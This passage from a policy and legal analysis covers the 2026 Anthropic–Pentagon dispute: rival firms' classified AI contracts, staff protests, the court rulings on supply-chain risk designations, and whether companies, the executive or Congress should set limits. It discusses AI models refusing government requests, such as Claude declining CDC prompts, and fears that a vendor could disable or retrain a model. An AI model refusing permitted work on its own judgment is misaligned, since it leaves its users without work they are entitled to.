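The sentence uses "should not", which is much weaker than "shall not". Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The phrase about human oversight could also apply to both surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would allow even mass surveillance if a suitable person were in charge.

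Google accepted other terms that OpenAI says it avoided. Tom's Hardware reported that Google has to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. According to Gizmodo, the agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". That clause addresses Hegseth's main complaint about Anthropic in almost the same words.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's contract lacked even this. He cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

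Google still turned down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google was nonetheless willing to supply a general model that the Pentagon might use for a similar purpose.

### How staff reacted

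The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a request for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google couldn't see what happened on classified networks, so only refusing the work could guarantee that its AI would not contribute to such harms. The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military.

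A similar protest had succeeded in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had since weakened employees' influence and that the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues didn't know about the new deal.

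Several Google employees left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, described his failed campaign against the contract in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July. A Google director had resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covered research engineer Sofia Liguori's departure in October. That month the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

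OpenAI lost at least one senior employee and faced a customer boycott over its deal, and it changed the contract within days. Google did not visibly change anything. Signing two months later may have helped Google, since by then the public had already argued about the subject and the terms no longer seemed unusual.

### The other suppliers, and what Congress has seen

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline. It has published no limits comparable to OpenAI's.

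On 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. DW listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that was building open models but had not yet released any model publicly. In a July letter to Hegseth about the deals, Democratic senator Warren (2026) counted eight because she included Oracle.

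The Pentagon gets models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and computing infrastructure from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026). A permissive term probably matters less in an infrastructure contract, since a developer can still attach limits to a model that runs on another company's servers. Claude, for example, reached the Pentagon through Amazon's cloud with its restrictions in place.

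Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked for the full contracts and for any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. This last question is especially relevant because the 2 March text includes a limit on bought data.

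The contract papers released in September left most of this unclear. OpenAI's included the redacted oversight section, while Google's and xAI's had none. But The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons ban it described is stronger than the published clause, which applies only where some rule requires human control. Either the signed contract is stricter than the published clause, or OpenAI is still describing the contract as stricter than it is.

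### How a willing substitute weakens a refusal

Palantir took over Project Maven when Google gave it up in 2018, so Google's employees kept their own work out of the project but didn't stop it. Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars, and The Next Web puts Maven's value to Palantir since then at $13 billion.

A substitute also weakens a developer that is still negotiating. The Pentagon gains by accepting a restriction only if that costs it less than changing supplier:

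r < (A − B) + s

Here r is the cost of the restriction to the department, A is the value of the developer's model, B is the value of the best alternative and s is the cost of switching. Suppose that Claude is worth 100, the best alternative is worth 80 and switching costs 30. The department should then accept any restriction that costs it less than 50. If the alternative improves to 95 and the department has done most of the switching, leaving a cost of 5, the limit falls to 10. A restriction that costs the department 20 is therefore worth accepting in the first case, but the same restriction is not worth accepting in the second.

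These numbers are invented, but the department did act to change the real ones. When Google signed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. Warren cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The deals put pressure on Anthropic whatever their purpose, but they would have made sense without the dispute, because a military has good reasons to want several suppliers, including reliability and price.

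Each company that signs also gives the next one another argument for signing. Google could tell its staff that its rivals had already accepted the same terms, and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, as Anthropic had discovered. An executive might sincerely believe that one more refusal would achieve nothing, and each developer that signs for that reason makes the belief more accurate for the others.

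One developer's model cannot always replace another's because the models are not identical, and the military reportedly kept using Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. One developer's refusal can also lead to better terms in its replacement's contract. OpenAI's February text did not mention bought data, and critics noticed the omission partly because Anthropic had just lost its contract over that subject. OpenAI added a clause about it three days later.

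## What the courts decided about the penalties

Anthropic challenged the penalties in two courts because federal law does not let any one court review all of them. Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to an exclusion under Section 4713, and the supplier must petition it within 60 days of the notice. That process did not cover President Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors or the Section 3252 designation, so Anthropic sued over those on 9 March in the federal district court in San Francisco, its home city.

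Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, decided the California case alone. Three judges heard the petition in Washington. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the government, and Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Lin first blocked the penalties on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before a case ends. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force for five months. Lawfare reported that both sides then agreed to let her decide the case on the written record. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Anthropic summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

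Anthropic won on most of its claims. The main argument it lost was that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited the relevant procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled against the order because of the motive behind it and the lack of a hearing. A president with a neutral reason might therefore be able to give a similar order.

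**Retaliation for speech.** In that court, a company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that negotiating a contract is not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because a negotiation can raise matters of great public concern and Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI. She found the motive in officials' words. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through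 the press". Lin also thought officials had little reason to announce the penalties on social media before starting the paperwork, unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused without comment. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under the restrictions for two years without calling the company untrustworthy. She also pointed to the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. By that logic, she reasoned, accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation.

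That last step is probably the weakest part of her opinion. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he would designate it if it refused, which implies he would not have done so if it had accepted. The government's later argument makes its security rationale look less sincere, but it doesn't show what Hegseth would have done in February.

Courts usually give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because telling every military contractor to shun a company goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

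The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only when combined with the loss of such a right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work on equal terms.

Lin relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that, unless the matter is urgent, the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. Lin thought such an exchange could have mattered here because Anthropic could easily have dispelled the main concern in the memorandum, that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

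Section 3252 is limited to risks from an "adversary", and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term. If distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant.

She also found that the department had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but nobody had amended the rule. Hegseth certified that no less intrusive measure was available, yet nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one.

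Michael wrote his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin compared this with a case in which the Supreme Court accepted an agency's reconsideration of a policy its leaders already disliked, partly because the agency spent six weeks on it. She concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext, a justification officials put together for a decision they had already made on other grounds.

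Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and granted a permanent injunction, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Trump was not a defendant, so her order binds the agencies that would carry out his instruction. Government lawyers had asked her to return the designation to the department for correction while leaving it in force. She refused because they had not shown that five months without the designation had harmed anyone.

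### The D.C. Circuit's decision to uphold Section 4713

On 8 April the judges in Washington refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case was pending, though they agreed to decide the case quickly. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts their four-page order with Lin's 43-page ruling of March. The judges based their order on the balance of harms during a war. They also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

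Henderson, one of the three judges who issued that order, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at the oral argument six weeks later, on 19 May, according to Courthouse News. Her positions are consistent, because a judge can think a challenge is strong and still decline to interfere with military purchasing before ruling on it.

The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things, and that this training can deny the user a function. According to Bot Mutiny, the court had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions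 were noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic has no access to its models once they are deployed, which helped it in the California case but not in this one. The majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It therefore treated the risk as coming from future models.

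Section 4713 also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the government had an obvious alternative, since it can decline to buy a model it dislikes. The majority replied that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every prime contractor's possible uses of Claude. This answers part of Dunbar's point, since the Pentagon can stop buying Claude itself and still receive it inside a contractor's product. But the Pentagon could also forbid Claude in particular contracts without declaring its maker a security risk.

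The ruling depends on a link between Anthropic's contract and its training. The majority seems to have reasoned that a company with strong views about how the military should use its model may train those views into the next version. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, but the majority relied on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, past refusals, and the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

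### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. In her view, verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" show that "manipulate" means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. She thought the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary reports the opposite, that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition.

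Henderson decided the case on the statute and did not rule on the First Amendment retaliation claim, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes. Two appellate judges have therefore ruled against that claim, and one trial judge has ruled for it.

Each reading of "manipulate" has good textual support. The differences in wording between Section 4713 and the older Section 3252 favour the majority. Congress wrote Section 4713 eight years after the law that became Section 3252, and could have copied the older definition. Instead, it replaced "an adversary" with "any person", used "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

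On the other hand, the word "otherwise" suggests that Congress had in mind manipulation similar to the acts listed before it. A literal reading would also cover much ordinary software. For example, a program that stops working when its licence expires is designed to deny its use, but few people would call its maker a supply-chain risk.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress described different threats in its statements about the law. Judges disagree about how much weight such statements deserve, and Frazier accepts that the statements alone do not settle a case.

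### Which disagreements are real

The courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws to different measures. The table lists those differences separately from the points where their reasoning conflicts.

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person that could deny a product's use | No, the statutes differ |
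| Can a supplier be a risk without hostile intent? | No, under Section 3252 | Yes, under Section 4713 | No, but Henderson disagrees with the majority |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Yes |
| When was Anthropic entitled to a hearing? | Before the penalties | Afterwards was soon enough | Yes, mostly |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The September ruling therefore did not find that Anthropic is an adversary, or that Lin misread that statute. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum, but only one fitted the statute he cited for it.

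#### Speech or contract

The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, and he accepted that the exclusion was a serious penalty. But he did not think the advocacy caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January, and they acted only after he refused their term.

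Lin noted that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. That timing doesn't much support either judge's view, because the statement was both a refusal and a public criticism. The ultimatum two days earlier is more informative and favours Katsas, because Hegseth made the designation conditional on the company's answer about the contract. Michael's memorandum favours Lin, because he listed the company's behaviour in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

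The two judges also read Hegseth's post differently. Katsas considered such rhetoric a poor basis for judging whether an official act is lawful, and he emphasised the passages about access to Claude for every lawful purpose. Lin treated the attacks on the company's ideology as direct evidence of Hegseth's motive.

The rulings conflict partly because Katsas and Lin assigned the burden of proof differently. As Katsas stated the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required Anthropic to prove that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. If officials had mixed motives, as seems likely, the party that has to separate them is at a disadvantage.

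The courts also reviewed measures of different scope. Lin had to account for bans that extended to civilian agencies and to contractors' unrelated business, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon excluded a supplier from its own systems, but it does not explain those wider bans. Anger at the company's public stance explains them better. The difference in scope does not fully reconcile the rulings, though, because Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which rested on the memorandum that Katsas considered adequate.

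#### Notice before or after

By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the department had sent Anthropic a further notice with supporting documents on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that any earlier mistake was harmless, meaning it had not affected the outcome, because Anthropic had already made its case and lost. It also found that the Constitution allowed the hearing to come afterwards because the department needed to move quickly.

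Lin considered harmlessness under Section 3252 and reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that Hegseth's commitment to his decision did not prove that fuller information could never have changed his mind. Her reasoning seems stronger on this point, because an official who has publicly called a decision final has much more to lose by reversing it than one who has not yet announced anything. A failed appeal in June is therefore weak evidence of how a private warning in February would have gone.

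It is harder to judge whether the matter was urgent. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. Both facts suggest the designation could have waited. The government could answer that a long removal has to start early and that the country was at war. Thirty days' notice would have moved the deadline for removing Claude from 1 September to about 1 October.

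### The Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier

Neither court required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's restrictions or to keep using Claude, and Anthropic never asked them to. Lin called the department "undisputedly free" to pick its AI vendor, and her injunction lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit held that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a relationship it considered dangerous.

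The lawsuits were therefore about the penalties for refusing to drop the restrictions. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the Pentagon can still insist that contractors allow any lawful use and give the work to a company that agrees. Neither court decided whether the restrictions were wise or whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

### What the rulings mean for other contractors

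The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more to other companies than Lin's does, although hers is longer and covers more measures. A district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but Congress requires every challenge under Section 4713 to go to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can adopt a different reading. Unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress intervenes, any federal agency can treat an openly stated limit in a product as a possible supply-chain risk.

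That could affect firms with no interest in AI policy. For example, a drone maker may program its aircraft not to fly near airports, and a mapping company may blur images of sensitive sites. Under the majority's definition, both arguably manipulate a product to deny a use. An agency would still need a written finding that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, and a court could review it. The majority also relied on specific evidence against Anthropic, including refusals that government users had experienced. A supplier without such evidence against it should be harder to exclude, though agencies can easily cite the court's acceptance of a "clean break" to reject a milder measure the supplier proposes.

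CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. As a trade association for computer and communications companies, CCIA would be expected to prefer a narrow definition. But Anthropic also had much support from outside the industry. Outsiders filed 15 briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit, including some from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves.

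The government had one such brief, in which Thayer argued that a vendor that controls a critical technology can create an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The majority's reading of the statute is close to this position.

Henderson worried most about the company that replaces Anthropic. She wrote that this company would have to accept whatever Hegseth asked for or "risk being designated a national security threat". Before this ruling, a supplier could assume that the worst result of a failed negotiation was a lost sale. Now it also risks losing the Pentagon work of every contractor that uses its product. Small suppliers may be affected most, since few could pay for two federal lawsuits or survive several months of nervous customers.

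A defender of the ruling could argue that the Pentagon has little to gain from using this power often, because companies would stop selling to it. That risk may restrain officials when many firms compete for the department's business and it needs their goodwill, but it would protect a single firm less if that firm had just refused a term its rivals had accepted.

In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors that use Claude to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the designation applies only to Pentagon work.

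Under the majority's reasoning, the government may not exclude a company for campaigning for AI regulation. But if the company also turns down a contract term, it will have to prove that it was excluded for the campaign rather than the refusal. Officials who want to punish a critic could make that nearly impossible to prove by first demanding a term the company won't accept.

### The rehearing petition and the other appeals

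On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or en banc (before all of the court's active judges). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also warned that other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

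Courts rarely grant such petitions, and usually do so because a case is exceptionally important or because the panel departed from earlier decisions. Anthropic claims both. The importance is easy to defend, since no other appeals court can correct the panel's reading of Section 4713. The company says the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment. The claimed conflict with Lin's judgment is more persuasive on retaliation and notice than on the statute, where the panel expressly avoided a conflict. *Hesai* looks like the most useful precedent for Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit insisted there on notice before a national security label is applied, then excused the lack of notice here only five weeks later.

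A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing. Morse thinks they probably will, because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the judges are willing to overrule a panel on such questions, but they are weak evidence of the odds without the number of similar rulings that the full court left alone.

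If the full D.C. Circuit grants Anthropic's petition to rehear the case, its rules would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment. The designation would still remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April. The full court had not announced a decision as of 20 November, when Morse was still predicting the vote. If it refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

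The California litigation may not be over either. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the government's appeal of the March injunction at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment has probably made that appeal pointless, since a permanent injunction replaces a preliminary one. The government would normally have had 60 days, until about the end of October, to file a new appeal against the August judgment, and it is unclear whether it did. In September WIRED expected both cases to face years of appeals, according to Bot Mutiny.

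## Whether companies, the executive or Congress should set the limits

Neither court had to decide who should limit the government's use of AI for surveillance and war. The administration thinks the executive should, because it answers to voters. Anthropic claims the right to refuse uses of its own product that it considers dangerous. Several senators want Congress to write the limits into law.

### The case for the executive

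Voters choose the president, who appoints and can dismiss the secretary of war. Congress can question both about a bad strike, and a court-martial can try an officer who breaks the law of war. Voters can't choose or remove Anthropic's executives. Thayer, who backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the officials who answer most directly to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

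This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's rules are good. Suppose the owner of a satellite network opposed the defence of a US ally and banned the military from using the network there. Many people who admire Anthropic's restrictions would want the government to overrule that owner. It is hard to state a principle that would let Anthropic restrict the military on moral grounds but forbid the satellite owner from doing the same.

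Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Some legislators have had a similar worry. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of an earlier defence bill that reserved a missile-defence function for federal employees and the armed forces. The section was apparently a response to companies that wanted to own the planned Golden Dome missile shield and license its use to the Pentagon. Critics of that arrangement feared that a contractor could shut off or restrict a critical system for arbitrary reasons.

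Voters can only hold officials accountable for what they know about, so the accountability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A mistaken air strike leaves wreckage, and reporters can count the dead. If an agency profiles a million people on a classified network, those people may never find out. Even members of Congress know little about the terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts. In July, Senator Warren was still asking the Pentagon for copies.

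The word "veto" also overstates Anthropic's power, since the company could not block any use of Claude Gov. The restrictions were hard for the department to avoid only while it had no good substitute for Claude.

"Any lawful use" also lets the department judge whether its own conduct is allowed. Its lawyers interpret the law, and its officials write the directive on autonomous weapons and approve the weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) highlights a line from Hegseth's January memorandum: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) He may be right during a war, but an official with that priority should probably not be the only person setting the limits. Members of Congress answer to voters too, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for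 the armed forces.

### The case for the company

Companies can ordinarily choose what they sell and on what terms. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The group conceded that the government may decline to hire a company that cannot fulfil a contract's terms, but argued that officials had blacklisted Anthropic across the government for its opinions. It also argued that US military technology has long benefited from private companies that innovate first and sell to the military later, whereas China's system is led by the state.

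TechNet and its co-signatories warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security finding. If they are right, the military would lose access to some good products.

But freedom of contract only entitles Anthropic to refuse a sale. The Pentagon is just as free to buy from Google, and a company's right to refuse is no reason to think that its limits are the right ones for the country.

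Anthropic's knowledge of how Claude fails is a better reason to defer to the company on weapons, but expert knowledge is usually a reason to consult the expert, not to hand over the decision. If the department knew Claude's error rate, it could weigh the risk of mistakes against the danger to its troops. Anthropic's knowledge is also a weak reason to defer to it on surveillance, because that restriction is not mainly about reliability.

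Amodei made a broader argument in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names four tools that autocrats could use against their own citizens:

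- swarms of fully autonomous weapons
- mass surveillance with AI
- personalised propaganda that continues for years
- AI advisers on strategy

Amodei considers autonomous weapons and strategic AI more complicated than the other two. The Decoder reports that his main worry is having too few "fingers on the button". Oppressive governments have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of these people refuse, resign or talk to reporters. Profiling a million people by hand would take thousands of analysts, but a few loyal operators with a capable model might be enough. If AI replaces the people who carry out orders, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

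This is the best argument for letting developers keep some limits, but a company is a poor replacement for thousands of people who can each refuse an order. A government can pressure one company much more easily than a whole army, and it can buy from a rival that sets no limits. Anthropic's restrictions also differ from a soldier's refusal because the company is not present when someone gives the order and may never hear of it.

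A model trained to refuse such orders would come closer to satisfying Amodei's argument. But the two restrictions exist only in the contract, and the government says a model that refuses orders is what it fears most. Such a model would also replace many people's judgement with one company's training decisions.

Critics cited by The Decoder had more basic doubts about Anthropic. Some accused it of spreading fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its Pentagon agreement and its partnership with Palantir, which helps immigration authorities track migrants. A company's limits will usually reflect its business as well as its principles. The two restrictions Anthropic refused to give up cover only two of Amodei's four tools.

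Retired senior military officers also filed briefs on Anthropic's side, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. But that case was about the designation, and someone can oppose it while believing that elected officials should set the limits.

### The case for Congress

Anthropic's contract limits bind only its own customers and last only as long as the contract. A law could bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it built itself or downloaded for free. A new secretary could not negotiate the law away, and auditors would have a rule to check agencies against.

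A law would also limit contracts that use the Pentagon's preferred term, "any lawful use." If Congress banned a use, every such contract would exclude it as soon as the ban took effect, without any developer having to ask.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing in early 2026 that there was "really no law" to guide their use of AI and that this was Congress's fault, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. She exaggerated, since surveillance law applies regardless of the software an agency uses. But no statute generally stops the Pentagon from using AI to analyse data it has bought on Americans, or from building autonomous weapons.

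The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a law against both should constrain it little. It had said much the same about Anthropic's restrictions, but it could object that a private company should not control the military, and that objection would not apply to a law passed by Congress.

The main problem with relying on Congress is that it is slow. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the department to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, but gave it until June 2027 to finish and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will release many new models before then. Detailed limits can also become outdated, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a strict law on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to reconsider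 it.

Congress might also decide to allow what Anthropic forbids. A developer's refusal would then matter more to people who disagree with the law, but it would be harder to defend as filling a gap legislators had overlooked.

The three answers can be compatible. Congress can set a minimum standard, the department can adopt stricter rules for itself, and a company can decline to sell for uses that both allow. They conflict when the government requires every supplier to give up its own conditions.

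### A standard clause for federal AI contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a new clause for its standing contracts with suppliers on 6 March, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes the main term, an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have taken precedence over a seller's own terms of sale and service.

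The draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Usage policies would have done little to limit agencies that bought AI under these terms, and many of the refusals trained into models would have breached the contract. If the clause had applied when Claude refused the CDC's prompts in 2025, the supplier might have been in breach, even though nobody at Anthropic had wanted Claude to refuse.

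A contract can't force a model to answer, so the burden would have fallen on the model's seller. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, even though it bought the model under standard online terms it could not negotiate.

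After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a much-changed draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft drops both provisions. The government's licence would cover only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and the commercially available features needed for that work.

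The March draft would have forbidden developers' limits. The June draft allows them but does not protect them. Under that draft, an agency that buys a model to summarise benefit claims would have no licence to use it to track protesters, but the agency could write a broader contract next time.

Some of the remaining terms could weaken a developer's position. Contractors must "ensure" that a model is truthful and does not favour "ideological dogma". Officials may test for this without warning, using benchmarks they need not disclose beforehand. An official who considered a refusal ideological might use this term against the contractor. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to record cases in which a model declines a government query. The draft also limits human access to government data, including users' prompts, which would make it harder for developers to look for misuse.

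But another term addresses the fear of hidden limits better than "any lawful use" does. Contractors would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model or making a planned material change to it. They would also have to report within seven days any change that might make the model's output less truthful or raise safety concerns. An agency could use the notice period to test the new version before relying on it.

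Comments on the June draft closed on 3 August, and no final version appears to be public. The clause would apply to contracts that GSA administers and would not replace Hegseth's January order on the Pentagon's own AI contracts.

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June may also weaken developers' limits by making it easier for agencies to switch models. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

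### The annual defence bill

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which authorises the Pentagon's programmes and sets rules for them. Members try to attach other proposals to it because few bills are so certain to pass. Recent versions have made the department tell Congress about autonomous weapons without restricting them:

- It must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
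- It must report each year, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- It must notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's reviews, with its reasons and the expected length of the waiver.

The committees should therefore hear about a revised directive even if the public does not. These duties don't affect a developer that wants its own limits.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in the bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved on 10 June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that aims to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The Arms Control Association reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon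 would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

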